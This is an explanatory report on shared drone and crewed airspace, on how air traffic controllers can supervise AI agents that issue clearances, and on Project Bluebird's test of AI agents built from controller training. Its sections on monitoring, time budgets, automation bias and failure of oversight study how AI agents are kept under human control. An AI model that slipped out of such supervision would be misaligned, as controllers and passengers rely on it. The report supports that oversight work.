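| FI3: very high drone density in all airspace, after 2028 | UTM providers, including by instructions in flight | Controllers, where they provide a separation service | Supervision and handling of exceptions |

Neither the second nor the third column of the table clearly covers conflicts between a drone and a crewed aircraft, although "separates crewed aircraft" could be read as including separation from drones. For these encounters, the CAA relies on coordination between ATM and UTM, backed by detect-and-avoid equipment that lets a drone sense and avoid other traffic. Unmanned Airspace reports that detect-and-avoid systems and UTM conflict resolution good enough for complex airspace are not yet widely available for routine commercial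 use. Until they are, someone must be named as responsible for keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart.

Regulation (EU) 2021/664, the EU's main U-space regulation, takes a simpler approach. When a state sets up U-space inside controlled airspace, drones and crewed aircraft under air traffic control must stay segregated. A movable boundary keeps them apart, so nobody has to separate them one by one. The rules call moving this boundary "dynamic airspace reconfiguration". However, drones lose the use of the whole closed area, including parts the crewed aircraft never enters.

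The British proposals have no legal force yet. The CAA plans to change the underlying regulation in 2028 and will use the policy as guidance until then. Its consultations closed on 28 August 2026, and it promised to publish a reply setting out the changes it would make. It doesn't seem to have done so yet, so the division of work in the table could still change.

### A rescue helicopter in the control zone

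Suppose a courier has six drones carrying blood samples across an airport's control zone, the controlled airspace that surrounds the runway and reaches down to the ground. The drones fly below 500 feet. A rescue helicopter needs to land at a road accident beneath their route.

The tower controller will probably learn of the conflict first, because the helicopter's pilot calls for a clearance and explains where the accident is. The UTM provider's software may also detect the conflict. Under the British proposals, the software predicts the paths of all participating aircraft and passes any conflict to its own resolution function or to ATC. But it predicts the helicopter's path from surveillance data, so the helicopter may appear to be flying past until it starts to turn and descend. The controller knows the helicopter's destination and needs a quick way to enter it into the system.

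The next step is to move the drones. In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2017/373, as amended for U-space, allows the air traffic control unit to temporarily shrink the area open to drones, sideways or vertically, to make room for a short-term change in crewed traffic. The unit must notify the U-space providers, which then have to check flights they have already authorised against the new limits and change or withdraw the authorisations.

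In Britain the chain of command is less clear. The CAA would require UTM providers to support temporary restrictions and coordinate them with air traffic providers. Its concept of operations also describes the state delegating to UTM providers the power to set restrictions for drones. Under these arrangements, controllers might be able to order a restriction that the UTM provider then carries out, or they might have to ask the provider for one. Having to ask could delay the restriction by a minute when a helicopter is on its way.

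What the controller sees depends on how the two systems are connected. The CAA wants controllers, UTM providers and the regulator to share "a single operational picture". In its medical delivery scenario, however, it names only the drone's operator as receiving an alert when a drone leaves its authorised volume. Its scenarios for fuller integration add the air traffic provider, and its general description of the service allows for alerts to ATC "where required". Alerts to ATC are clearly required in the helicopter's case, because a stray drone is the one most likely to be in its way.

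The controller closes an area two nautical miles across around the accident. A drone in the middle, flying at 30 knots, needs two minutes to leave, and a helicopter at 120 knots covers four miles in that time. So the controller has to close the area while the helicopter is more than four miles away, or make it wait. The controller also needs to see that all six drones have landed or left before letting the helicopter descend, because sending the closure doesn't guarantee that they have.

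If the link between a drone and its pilot fails, the CAA expects the equipment to switch automatically to another path, such as from a mobile network to a satellite. If every path fails, the drone follows the contingency procedure that its operator filed with the flight plan. The controller can plan for this only if the display shows that procedure, since "return to base" might take the drone straight across a helicopter's approach.

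If the link between ATC and the UTM provider fails, all six drones may keep flying on authorisations that the controller believes are no longer valid. The controller should then treat the area as occupied and keep the helicopter out until someone confirms by telephone that it is clear. A safer design would make authorisations near an airport expire unless the provider keeps renewing them, so that a loss of contact also clears the airspace. However, every network fault would then bring drones down, and a drone descending onto a busy road can be more dangerous than one that stays in the air.

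### Can a person approve every flight?

Speakers from NASA and industry argue that people cannot keep making every decision. In *AI For Air Traffic Control and Advanced Air Mobility*, Sultan (2025), who directs NASA's airspace operations and safety programme, expects operations to rise from tens of thousands to millions and argues that a "human-centric approach" to airspace services limits growth. He wants people "over the loop" once the system is mature, which seems to mean supervising rather than approving. In CANSO's *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, Andres Van Swalm, whose company Unifly sells UTM software, goes further, arguing that a process nobody can automate "will not scale safely" and that controllers should deal with drones only in exceptional cases, such as when one threatens a crewed aircraft.

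The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations has long held that controllers must keep overall control of the system and remain active users of its automation. Regulators take a similar position on crewed traffic, and the CAA leaves the separation of crewed aircraft to controllers even in its most automated scenario.

Suppose a controller needs 15 seconds to check and approve one decision, and each drone flight requires three decisions (the initial authorisation and two changes on the way). A controller who does nothing else could approve 240 decisions an hour, enough for 80 flights.

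The CAA cites outside reports that forecast more than 700,000 drones in British airspace. If each flew once a day, spread evenly over 12 hours, there would be about 58,000 flights an hour, and three decisions per flight would make 175,000 decisions an hour. That would take about 730 controllers working at once if each decision took 15 seconds, or 2,900 if each took a minute. Employing that many controllers to approve drone deliveries would be extremely expensive but physically possible, and many of the drones would fly where no controller works anyway, so the national total is a weaker argument against human approval than it seems.

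The peak in a single control zone provides the stronger argument, and Sultan and Van Swalm are right that approval of every decision fails there. With 200 drone flights an hour, the tower would face 600 decisions an hour, or one every six seconds, while also handling airliners. In theory, three extra controllers could approve them. But four people working the same small piece of airspace have to coordinate with each other, which takes up some of the time the extra controllers were meant to save.

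Having the controller handle only the exceptions works if there are few of them. If 2% of those 200 flights need a person for two minutes each, the controller spends eight minutes an hour on drones. At 20%, the drones would need 80 minutes of attention every hour, which is more than one controller can give. Anyone proposing this arrangement should therefore have to show the exception rate, measured in realistic traffic and bad weather.

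Many exceptions can also arise at once. In a busier zone, the same helicopter might affect 30 drones. A controller who took 15 seconds to move each one would need seven and a half minutes, during which the helicopter would fly 15 miles. The controller could instead close the area with one decision. Van Swalm makes the same point about U-space, where a controller can set up a no-fly zone with a single action and the drones automatically land or leave.

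Neither side needs a controller to approve each drone's route, so they disagree less than it seems. The CAA itself puts automation at the centre of UTM and wants routine drone flights without extra work for controllers. A person can realistically keep authority only over the boundary, and needs enough information to know when to move it. The industry case goes too far in treating controllers' involvement mainly as a workload problem. The loss of skill that EASA asks applicants to guard against is also a risk here, and a controller cannot exercise real responsibility for 200 drones that nobody can follow.

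### Controllers supervising drones at Delft

Experiments can test whether controllers are able to use that authority well. Janisch (2026), in *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, ran three team simulations in which tower controllers handled arriving and departing aircraft while supervising an automated UTM system. The research was partly funded through AURA, a European project on connecting ATM and UTM.

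In the first simulation, controllers could draw geofences, which are virtual boundaries that drones must not cross. The display also showed the drones' intentions and the constraints on their routes. Geofences alone did not give controllers precise enough control, because they could not tell the system where drones should go instead and had trouble predicting how it would reroute them.

Janisch therefore added commands to the second simulation that let controllers tell individual drones to reroute, circle where they were, or land. Most controllers took an active approach and steered drones around crewed aircraft one by one, much as they would handle ordinary traffic. Others took a passive approach and closed larger areas, accepting that drones would fly less efficiently. Controllers preferred the passive approach when they were busy.

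In the third simulation, which tested the limits of the concept, Janisch added a tool that highlighted where drones would come into conflict with crewed aircraft, and let controllers activate several geofences at once. The tool helped controllers detect conflicts, but they could not always resolve them, and there were several losses of separation. Controllers who used the active approach struggled most. Janisch concludes that the passive approach seemed safest overall, and that individual commands are best kept as a last resort when a conflict is close.

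This is useful evidence that an alert and an override button are not enough for oversight, since these controllers had both and aircraft still got too close. The comparison between the two approaches is weaker evidence. Controllers chose how to work, so the difference in safety may partly reflect who chose which approach, or the traffic they faced at the time. They had also been trained in active control, and longer practice with geofences might have changed the results.

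Janisch blames the concept of operations as well as the display. Controllers could not predict the UTM system's decisions well enough, and closing airspace was a poor way to solve a conflict that was already close. He recommends permanently separating drones from the standard routes of crewed aircraft and using dynamic closures only for unscheduled flights, such as rescue helicopters. He also suggests having someone other than the tower controller manage drone airspace.

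### What shared airspace requires

The first requirement is clear authority over boundaries. For each piece of airspace, a specification should name the role that can close it to drones without the UTM provider's consent, and the role that can reopen it. If a separate airspace manager does this work, as Janisch suggests, the tower controller still needs the power to close airspace in an emergency, because the helicopter's pilot will be talking to the tower. A provider can test this by measuring the time from the pilot's call until the last drone leaves, at the highest drone traffic it intends to allow.

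That measurement depends on a common traffic picture. The controller and the UTM provider should see the same drones in the same places, with the age of each position shown, because a frozen display looks much like one with little traffic. The controller also needs to see whether the provider has received a closure and how each drone will respond to it. The CAA's working assumption is that, in controlled airspace, all of this information will pass through a common information provider, a central hub for data from both systems. Its role is still undecided. According to the CAA's *Future Air Traffic Management* page, NATS's en route business proposed such a function in 2025, and the CAA has been working on advice to the government about it. A single hub would help keep the two pictures the same, but its failure could remove both at once, so controllers need a fallback that doesn't depend on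 it.

Handovers between controllers and the UTM provider's software need as much care as handovers between sectors. When a controller tells a drone to circle, the software has to stop sending that drone instructions, or the drone may receive two that conflict. The controller should be able to see that the software has stopped, and should have to hand the drone back explicitly afterwards. When the software passes a conflict to ATC, it should remain responsible and keep working on a solution until the controller accepts the conflict. Otherwise, there will be some seconds in which neither is dealing with it.

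Finally, the system has to behave safely when no human answers. A drone waiting to enter controlled airspace should stay out if nobody replies. One already inside needs a plan that works without a reply, such as leaving by a set route or landing at a site checked beforehand, and the plan has to keep it clear of the runway approaches. Testers can check this by cutting links at random moments and by leaving alerts unanswered, both with the drones spread out and with many of them close together. They should also test the case where every link works but the controller is too busy with an airliner to respond.

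## What a controller needs in order to supervise an AI agent

Oversight requires several conditions at once, and it can fail if one is missing. For example, a tower controller who is talking to an airliner when a drone alert arrives may be unable to supervise the drones, even with a good display and full authority over the airspace.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight in any field, separates monitoring from intervention. To monitor a system, people must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must still be an action that would work. For a controller supervising an AI agent, these preconditions and clear responsibility amount to six requirements that a provider can check.

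| Condition | What to check | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the controller can notice and correct a wrong clearance before the aircraft lose separation | Slow but realistic corrections take longer than the traffic allows |
| Information | Whether the controller can see the agent's plan and compare it with independent data | The only sign of an error would have to come from the agent |
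| Authority | Whether the controller can reject a clearance or switch the agent off without asking anyone | A supervisor has to agree first, or the agent sends the rejected clearance again |
| Spare attention | Whether other duties leave time to check | The controller checks the agent only when traffic is light |
| Skill | Whether the controller can take back all the traffic in the sector | The sector holds more aircraft than the controller can handle unaided |
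| Responsibility | Whether everyone knows who answers for each clearance | The controller answers for clearances there was no time to check |

Authority is probably the easiest to provide. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic case, controllers and their supervisors can override the AI immediately and disable it if it malfunctions. But the researchers also list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a risk, so a specification should state which of them acts first.

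### A time budget

Two airliners flying head-on at the same level, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they start 80 miles apart, they breach the 5-mile separation minimum after closing 75 miles, which takes about 4.7 minutes.

The turn takes some of that time. If both aircraft fly at the same speed and one turns through an angle θ when they are a distance D apart, they will pass D × sin(θ/2) from each other. If an aircraft could change heading instantly, it would have to turn 30 degrees while the two were still about 19 miles apart to pass 5 miles clear, which is about 54 seconds before they would otherwise breach the minimum. A real turn at one degree a second takes 30 seconds, but it adds only about 15 seconds because the aircraft moves sideways as it turns. The turn therefore has to begin about 70 seconds before the breach would occur.

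The other times below are assumptions, which a provider should replace with measurements. In the first case, the agent detects the conflict and proposes the turn. In the second, the aircraft are safely at different levels until the agent wrongly clears one to the other's level, 80 miles before they would meet. Timing starts when the crew receives that clearance.

| Step | Agent proposes a solution | Agent has issued a wrong clearance |
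|---|---|---|
| Agent detects the conflict and displays its advice | 15 s | – |
| Controller notices | 10 s | 60 s |
| Controller checks the advice, or works out a correction | 20 s | 45 s |
| Controller stops the agent sending further instructions | – | 10 s |
| Radio exchange, including readback | 20 s | 20 s |
| Pilot's response | 15 s | 15 s |
| Turn (calculated) | 70 s | 70 s |
| **Total** | **150 s** | **220 s** |
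| **Left over from 281 s** | **131 s** | **61 s** |

On these figures, the agent could start working on its advice when the aircraft were as little as 45 miles apart. For the controller to have time to correct a wrong clearance, the aircraft would have to be nearly 64 miles apart when the agent issued it. If the agent issued it at 60 miles, the controller would have 206 seconds for a correction that takes 220.

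Most of the difference comes from how long the controller takes to notice the problem. Advice directs the controller to the right pair of aircraft, but a wrong clearance looks like a correct one. A separate conflict alert may help if it doesn't rely on the same mistaken data as the agent. Otherwise the controller has to find the error by scanning the traffic, and if that takes more than about two minutes, no margin is left even at 80 miles. A provider should therefore measure how long the slowest controllers take to notice, because an average could hide delays that are too long.

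The controller can sometimes save time by sending the aircraft back to its old level, if that level is still free. Descending 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds, half a minute less than the turn. A display that shows the previous clearance beside the new one would make this easier.

Another way to gain time is to show the controller each clearance before the agent sends it. The designer must then decide what happens if the controller doesn't respond. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a prototype for control towers that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. If the controller does nothing for a short period, the system applies its suggestion. Controllers who tried it said they would probably use it when they were busy, but that is also when a lack of response is most likely to mean they haven't looked at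 the suggestion. Acting without a response may be tolerable for a runway order if the controller still gives the landing and take-off clearances. For clearances that separate aircraft, the agent should need explicit approval or fall back on a plan already known to be safe.

### Why competent controllers miss errors

A controller who supervises a good agent gets very little practice at finding errors. If the agent issues 60 clearances an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes a mistake about every 167 hours. A controller who supervises it for five hours a day would see one about every 33 working days. Every check in between confirms that the agent was right, so the controller comes to see checking as pointless.

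Automation bias can develop this way in conscientious people. Kirwan, reviewing decades of human factors research, reports that it affects both experienced and new users and that training does not easily cure it. One form is "looking but not seeing", in which a person has the contradictory evidence in view but has stopped comparing it with the machine's output.

The best-known experiments with controllers are about twenty years old. *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001) found that professional controllers were worse at detecting conflicts in simulated traffic when they only monitored it than when they actively controlled it. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced controllers with a tool that detected conflicts. They performed better and had a lower workload when the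 tool was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to find that conflict than controllers working without the tool.

These results apply to an AI agent only with caution. The 2005 tool detected conflicts but did not issue clearances, and the simulated pilots were freer to choose their own routes than airline pilots are today. A result based on one missed conflict also cannot give a general error rate. But an agent that issues clearances takes over more of the controller's work than that tool did, so there is little reason to expect its supervisor to be more alert.

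Evidence from real operations is more encouraging. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 conflict alerts at American en route centres, nearly half of them false. They expected controllers at centres with more false alerts to respond late to genuine ones or ignore them, but found no sign of either. Controllers were still separating the traffic themselves and had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so they didn't depend on it to detect conflicts. An active controller with an unreliable alert may therefore be safer than a passive one with a very reliable agent, though no single experiment has compared the two in air traffic control.

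Controllers build their mental picture of traffic partly by planning what to do with it. To give the next clearance, they have to work out where each aircraft will be in five minutes. In their air traffic case, Gaube and colleagues describe AI so capable that controllers "do not have to rely on mental simulations of flight trajectories". That would reduce workload, but a controller who no longer runs those simulations loses the best way to spot a wrong clearance.

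According to IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of controllers' associations, giving simple tasks to AI helps controllers at busy times because they can concentrate on the complex ones. At quiet times it leaves them with even less to do, and their awareness may suffer. Maastricht's plan for ARGOS would still fully automate basic situations, so its safety case could not rely on a controller's vigilance.

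Recent trials of prototypes provide weaker evidence about missed errors than the older experiments. Kirwan reports on three assistants from HAIKU, a European research project, two for pilots and one for tower controllers. He says users noticed when something was incorrect, usually because of an error in the database, and did not trust the assistants too much. But he gives no count of errors found and missed, the users knew they were testing prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise a malfunction. People who expect a prototype to fail will probably check it more carefully than a product that has worked for three years. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months rather than days, which would test complacency much better.

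Controllers can also trust an agent too little. Many users in HAIKU said that one serious mistake would destroy their trust and they would stop using the tool. If a provider promises near-perfect performance, controllers may therefore become complacent and then be unwilling to use the agent after its first serious error. Showing them the agent's typical mistakes during training, as Kirwan recommends, should help with both complacency and loss of trust.

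### Being able to take the traffic back

If the agent fails, the controller has to take over all of its traffic at once. Under IFATCA's existing policy, controllers who are responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their area safely when their tools fail (quoted in its *Review of Automation Policies*, 2024).

This limits how much capacity AI can add. Suppose one controller can safely handle 14 aircraft unaided, and the provider uses an agent to raise the sector's limit to 20. If the agent fails when there are 20 aircraft in the sector, even a controller who has kept their skills will have six too many, with more on the way. The provider would have to keep the limit at 14, have a second controller ready, or show that it can cut the flow into the sector before the first controller is overloaded. Gaube and colleagues note that many organisations keep basic backup systems that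 let all aircraft land safely if the main ones become unusable. These help only if there are enough people to operate them, which is why Kirwan asks designers whether there are enough skilled staff to recover from a failure of the AI.

Skill matters even when the numbers are manageable, and some of the clearest recent evidence that it fades comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which Gaube and colleagues cite, covered four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the fall, and spotting a growth on a screen is different from separating aircraft.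 It still suggests that experienced professionals may lose some of their unaided skill within months.

The usual remedy is practice. IFATCA's technical and professional committees proposed in 2024 that controllers train for automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year. They gave no data for that interval, and a year seems long for a skill that controllers may hardly use in between. The tower controllers in HAIKU suggested using the assistant only some of the time. This would keep them in practice on real traffic, but they said they would use it mainly when busy, so they would get the least practice in heavy traffic, where a failure would do the most harm.

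Practice can preserve a skill only if the controller has already learned it. Today's controllers can compare an agent's clearance with thousands they have given themselves. Someone who trains alongside an agent from the beginning won't have that experience. Kirwan makes the same point about future pilots. A provider should therefore expect new controllers to qualify on the sector without the agent before they supervise it.

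IFATCA offers a method for identifying which skills are at risk. A team takes the ten competencies that ICAO defines for controllers, such as conflict resolution, coordination and workload management, and rates the new technology's effect on each element from −2 to +2. For the Medway agent that issues routine level changes, the team might give workload management +1 and conflict resolution −1. Adding these ratings together would be a mistake, because a lighter workload doesn't make up for losing the ability to resolve conflicts. IFATCA also warns that controllers who oppose the technology may bias the ratings, and suggests that human factors specialists act as intermediaries between controllers and designers.

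### Explanations, and advice in the controller's own style

An explanation helps a controller check an agent when it points to something the controller can verify. For example, HAIKU's tower assistant moves an arriving British Airways aircraft ahead of a departing KLM one because the arrival is faster than expected, which leaves too small a gap for the take-off. The controller can check this reason against the arrival's speed on the radar. According to Kirwan, one line of explanation was usually enough, and there was little time for more.

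A confidence score or a fluent account of the agent's reasoning is much harder to verify. If the agent is using the wrong wind data, its explanation will probably repeat the error and still sound reasonable. Kirwan doubts that explanations of AI can ever be completely trustworthy, because they only approximate what the system did. He therefore recommends showing controllers critical information that the AI has not filtered, so that they can judge the traffic independently.

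Research in other fields supports this caution. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. They cite Cecil and colleagues (2024), who found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice when people selected job candidates. In an earlier study by Gaube and others, explanations did help doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays. That benefit came with correct advice, though, and an overseer needs help most when the advice is wrong.

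A test of explanations should therefore include wrong proposals with plausible explanations. Suppose that controllers without explanations accept 90% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 97% and 50%, controllers accept more of the agent's proposals but supervise it worse, because they catch fewer of its mistakes. Explanations improve supervision if they raise the first figure to 97% and cut the second to 10%. Overall acceptance would be similar in both cases because most proposals will be right, so a trial needs to report the two rates separately.

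The same problem arises when an agent imitates the controller's own way of working. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) tested this by recording how 16 experienced controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator, then showing them resolutions presented as an automated system's advice. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions, disguised so that the controller would not recognise them. Others came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently but safely. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but still rejected some of them.

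Because all the solutions were workable, the experiment shows only that a familiar style makes good advice easier to accept, not that it would help controllers catch more errors. Familiarity could make an unusual clearance stand out, but it could also hide an error in a plan that resembles what the controller would have done. Researchers would need to plant errors in both familiar and unfamiliar advice to find out which effect is stronger.

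Until someone does, matching the shared practice of a control centre seems safer than matching each person. IFATCA wants AI to fit controllers' working practices and culture, which is reasonable because colleagues have to understand each other's traffic. An agent tuned to one controller would leave the next with traffic planned to someone else's preferences when the shift changes.

### Where the guidance conflicts

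Kirwan's paper, the IFATCA guidance and the framework by Gaube and colleagues agree that controllers should help design the system and that someone must keep monitoring it after it enters service, but they differ on more basic matters.

| Issue | Kirwan | IFATCA | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 165 detailed requirements in eight areas | Nine principles and a four-step process | A template for documenting who oversees what |
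| Levels of automation | Uses EASA's levels | Advises against using levels at all | Records autonomy as one item among many |
| What AI may do | Covers systems up to Level 3A | Support the controller, who stays in control | In the air traffic case, mainly predict and recommend |
| Information for the controller | Layered explanations, trade-offs and rejected data | Several options only if they don't overload the controller | Signals that are timely and easy to notice |

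The disagreement about what AI may do has the largest consequences. IFATCA's policy is that AI-based systems should only support the controller's decisions and must not replace them. That would rule out the Medway agent, however well it performed, because it issues level changes without approval. Kirwan's requirements would allow the agent if the controller could understand it, reject its actions and recover from its failures. A provider has to choose between these positions, because no interface design can reconcile them. The time budget supports IFATCA's position for conflicts, since the controller has more than twice the time margin when the agent only proposes a wrong clearance as when that clearance is already in force. IFATCA's case is weaker for a level change with no other traffic nearby, where asking for approval takes up the controller's attention and prevents very little.

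IFATCA objects to automation levels because they treat people and machines as separate and make full automation look like the goal. EASA uses levels, but a level alone doesn't show whether the person has the time or skill to do their part. Kirwan's list of 165 questions is more useful for checking that. Design teams typically took a full day to work through it. Only 51 of the questions overlap with EASA's guidance. The rest cover topics such as staffing and user acceptance, which a regulator may not ask about.

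Kirwan wants controllers to be able to see what the AI ignored and which trade-offs it made, while IFATCA worries that even a few options may be too many in a complex situation. Both can be right at different times, so the controller could see a single proposal with a one-line reason while working, and open the alternatives when there is time or after the shift. The time budget should include only what the controller must read before acting.

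Gaube and colleagues are the most optimistic about air traffic control, where they say infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of". This may be true of tools that predict and recommend, because the controller can ignore them. The 14-second shortfall in the time budget shows that it is not a safe assumption for an agent that acts. They also write that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of several interacting agents. A provider with an agent in each of several neighbouring sectors should give these warnings more weight than the claim that infeasible oversight is rare.

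The framework is better on oversight that doesn't happen in real time. Besides the controller, it includes engineers who look for patterns of error over weeks and compliance staff who can demand changes or suspend a system. These roles would cover the slow decline in performance that a controller is unlikely to notice.

### Who answers for a bad clearance

Controllers have good reason to worry about being blamed for decisions that weren't really theirs. Kirwan describes a "double-bind" in which, after an accident, a court may ask why a controller didn't recognise that an AI's advice was bad, or why they rejected advice that was good. Nobody can prosecute the AI, and most judges and juries would struggle to work out what its developers did wrong. Kirwan thinks the issue could be a deal-breaker for controllers' unions. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe overseers who become scapegoats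 for the failings of designers and employers.

Under IFATCA policy, controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data that they could not check, or for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory. IFATCA is a professional federation, and its policy doesn't bind any court.

The obvious reply is that authority and responsibility belong together. IFATCA's policy also says that controllers must keep complete control. Controllers who can overrule every clearance have less reason to check them if they aren't responsible for any. European aviation law already encourages a "just culture", in which the industry learns from honest mistakes and punishes only recklessness or intent to harm. Defenders of the present system can therefore argue that controllers need no special immunity for AI. But just culture is only partly reassuring, because criminal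 law differs between countries and hindsight makes an error look easier to spot than it was.

IFATCA's rule about data is a better model than its rule about advisories, because it excuses controllers only for what they could not check. The advisory rule has no such condition, possibly because "resolution advisory" usually means an instruction from an aircraft's onboard collision avoidance system, which pilots follow even if it contradicts the controller. The rule is sensible if it covers only those instructions, but it should not automatically extend to everything an AI agent on the ground tells an aircraft to do.

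A provider could apply the data rule to the agent's clearances. Controllers would answer for a clearance if they had the time, information and authority to correct it, and the provider would answer for the rest. Logs can supply much of the evidence. If a wrong clearance left 150 seconds before the aircraft lost separation, and tests had shown that a correction takes 220 seconds, the controller could not have prevented the loss of separation, and investigators should ask who approved the agent for traffic that close together. IFATCA argues that designers, managers and other decision-makers share responsibility for how the whole system performs. Investigators can apply this principle after an accident only if the provider has already recorded who set the agent's limits, who accepted the time budget and who decided how much traffic the sector could take.

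## Building a test for AI agents from controller training

Before a provider can set limits for an AI agent, it has to know how well the agent controls traffic on its own. Project Bluebird tests this with Machine Basic Training (MBT), adapted from the first practical course NATS gives trainee controllers. NATS and UKRI, the UK's public research funding body, jointly fund the project. According to NATS, more than 40 experts are involved, and the agents could one day help and perhaps advise controllers.

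*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) places the agents in the test between Levels 2 and 3 on EASA's scale because they choose and carry out actions, with varying scope for a person to override them.

### Why use a training course?

Researchers have tried to automate the controller's decisions for more than 50 years, first with hand-written rules and more recently with methods such as reinforcement learning. Carvell and colleagues think progress has been slow largely because researchers simplify the problem until their chosen technique can handle it, and it is then no longer the problem controllers face. For example, if a researcher puts every aircraft at the same level and rewards an agent for keeping them 5 miles apart, the agent may become excellent at turning aircraft. But it cannot learn to stop BAW123's climb a thousand feet below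 AEU666, which is often the simplest solution.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), who work on the same project, say in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that the most significant barrier to operational use is that air traffic control is safety-critical and so demands exceptionally high levels of assurance. Even an agent that had learned the real job would need to meet that demand.

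Good controlling is also hard to measure with numbers. The project's simulator, BluebirdDT, automatically counts losses of separation, estimates fuel burn and checks whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed. Pepper and colleagues say these measures don't fully capture whether a decision was appropriate. For example, BAW123 would burn less fuel by climbing straight through AEU666's level than by stopping below it, so if the two aircraft happened to miss each other, a simple score would rank the riskier plan first.

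Keane and colleagues describe a "technical safety" measure intended to correct this. It adds wide margins of uncertainty to the predicted paths and checks whether the aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. Somebody still has to choose the margins, and the measure will reject clearances that any instructor would accept if they are too wide, or accept plans that depend on luck if they are too narrow. For now, the project relies on instructors' judgement and plans to use that judgement to refine its numerical measures.

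Carvell and colleagues cite as a precedent other researchers' tests of language models on the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. Those exams consist of text, whereas a controller has to make decisions while aircraft keep moving. The project could use NATS's existing course, which already had simulator exercises, an agreed standard and instructors who knew how to apply it.

### The Area Basic course

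All new NATS trainees take the five-month Area Basic course. In the classroom they study subjects such as aviation law, weather, aircraft performance and controlling techniques. They also work through about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor's guidance. A person called a "pseudo-pilot" plays the part of the aircraft crews and answers the trainee by voice.

The exercises take place in Medway, the fictional sector in which BAW123 and AEU666 met. NATS designed it to resemble several kinds of en route airspace and to produce difficult situations. Instructors grade trainees on six competencies:

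- Safety: ensuring separation, not just staying outside the minimum
- Controlling: using headings, climbs and descents to get aircraft through the sector, with allowance for how each one performs
- Planning: anticipating traffic and deciding early how to handle it
- Coordination: making agreements with neighbouring sectors in good time and keeping to them
- Communication: using the correct radio phrases, managing the frequency and answering pilots
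- Human factors: attitude to training, resilience after mistakes and other personal qualities

Most of the exercises are formative, which trainees use for practice. The college hides the summative exercises, which are the exam, until the day trainees take them. EASA's *AMC and GM to Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340*, guidance on the EU's version of the training rules, makes a similar distinction and advises colleges not to treat formative evaluation as an assessment.

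Project Bluebird kept this division. Developers can run their agents on the formative exercises as often as they like, and instructors have commented on the agents' performance. The summative exercises are the hidden test. Both sets belong to NATS, which does not publish them, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test. The project has said it will release a comparable sector and exercises as open source.

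### From the regulation to the test

The chain of requirements behind MBT starts with the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. It covers controllers' licences, the organisations that train controllers, and the people who instruct and assess them. Its basic training syllabus has nine subjects, from aviation law to human factors.

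The second link is the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2020), known as CAP 794. Carvell and colleagues describe it as organising the regulation's objectives by type of control and adding detail. Its foreword describes a narrower purpose, to add UK-specific content such as British wake turbulence categories. Anyone tracing an objective back to the law therefore needs both CAP 794 and the regulation.

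NATS then lists the objectives in an internal document, the Verification and Cross Reference Index, which records how the college teaches and assesses each one. The college assesses 39 objectives, such as "Identify separation problems", through practical work, and the project built MBT from these. MBT leaves out the written and oral exams, which test trainees' knowledge of subjects such as aviation law.

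The regulation governs the training of people, and no regulator has approved an AI agent by this route. When Carvell and colleagues call the curriculum "regulator-certified", they mean the course that NATS teaches to human trainees. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 584*, the regulator certifies training organisations and approves their initial courses. Colleges must also submit their course designs, according to the authority's *Air traffic controllers licensing and certification compliance matrix*. These rules do not cover software that takes the exam, or the changes the project made to the exam so that software could take it. Carvell and colleagues list talks with the regulator about a more formal framework as future work.

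The chain is still useful because it links each skill in the test to a reason a controller needs it. Developers who write their own tests can easily leave out whatever their agent does badly. To do that here, they would have to remove an objective from a published or documented list, and others could ask why.

A provider in the EU would need to build its own chain. An EU amendment on EUR-Lex shows that the EU has been revising its version of the regulation to set performance standards based on competencies, so the British and European requirements may diverge.

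### What the test includes and leaves out

Over a year, the project held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which objectives an agent should meet. The participants tried to keep as many as possible and to remove those that would complicate the engineering without belonging to the core task of resolving conflicts and guiding traffic. They also divided the objectives into more specific behaviours, drawing heavily on an ICAO manual about assessing controllers.

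The resulting list has 64 criteria, of which 39 are in scope, 3 partly in scope and 22 out of scope. The NATS index also has 39 objectives, but they are a different set that includes communication and human factors, so the matching numbers seem to be a coincidence.

| Competency | In scope | Partly in scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 criteria: ensure separation; resolve catch-up, crossing and head-on conflicts; react when a situation may become unsafe | – | 1: tell crews about nearby traffic |
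| Planning | 10: predict the traffic, find conflicts, plan safe solutions, set priorities, issue clearances in time | – | 2: keep flight strips up to date and mark conflicts on them |
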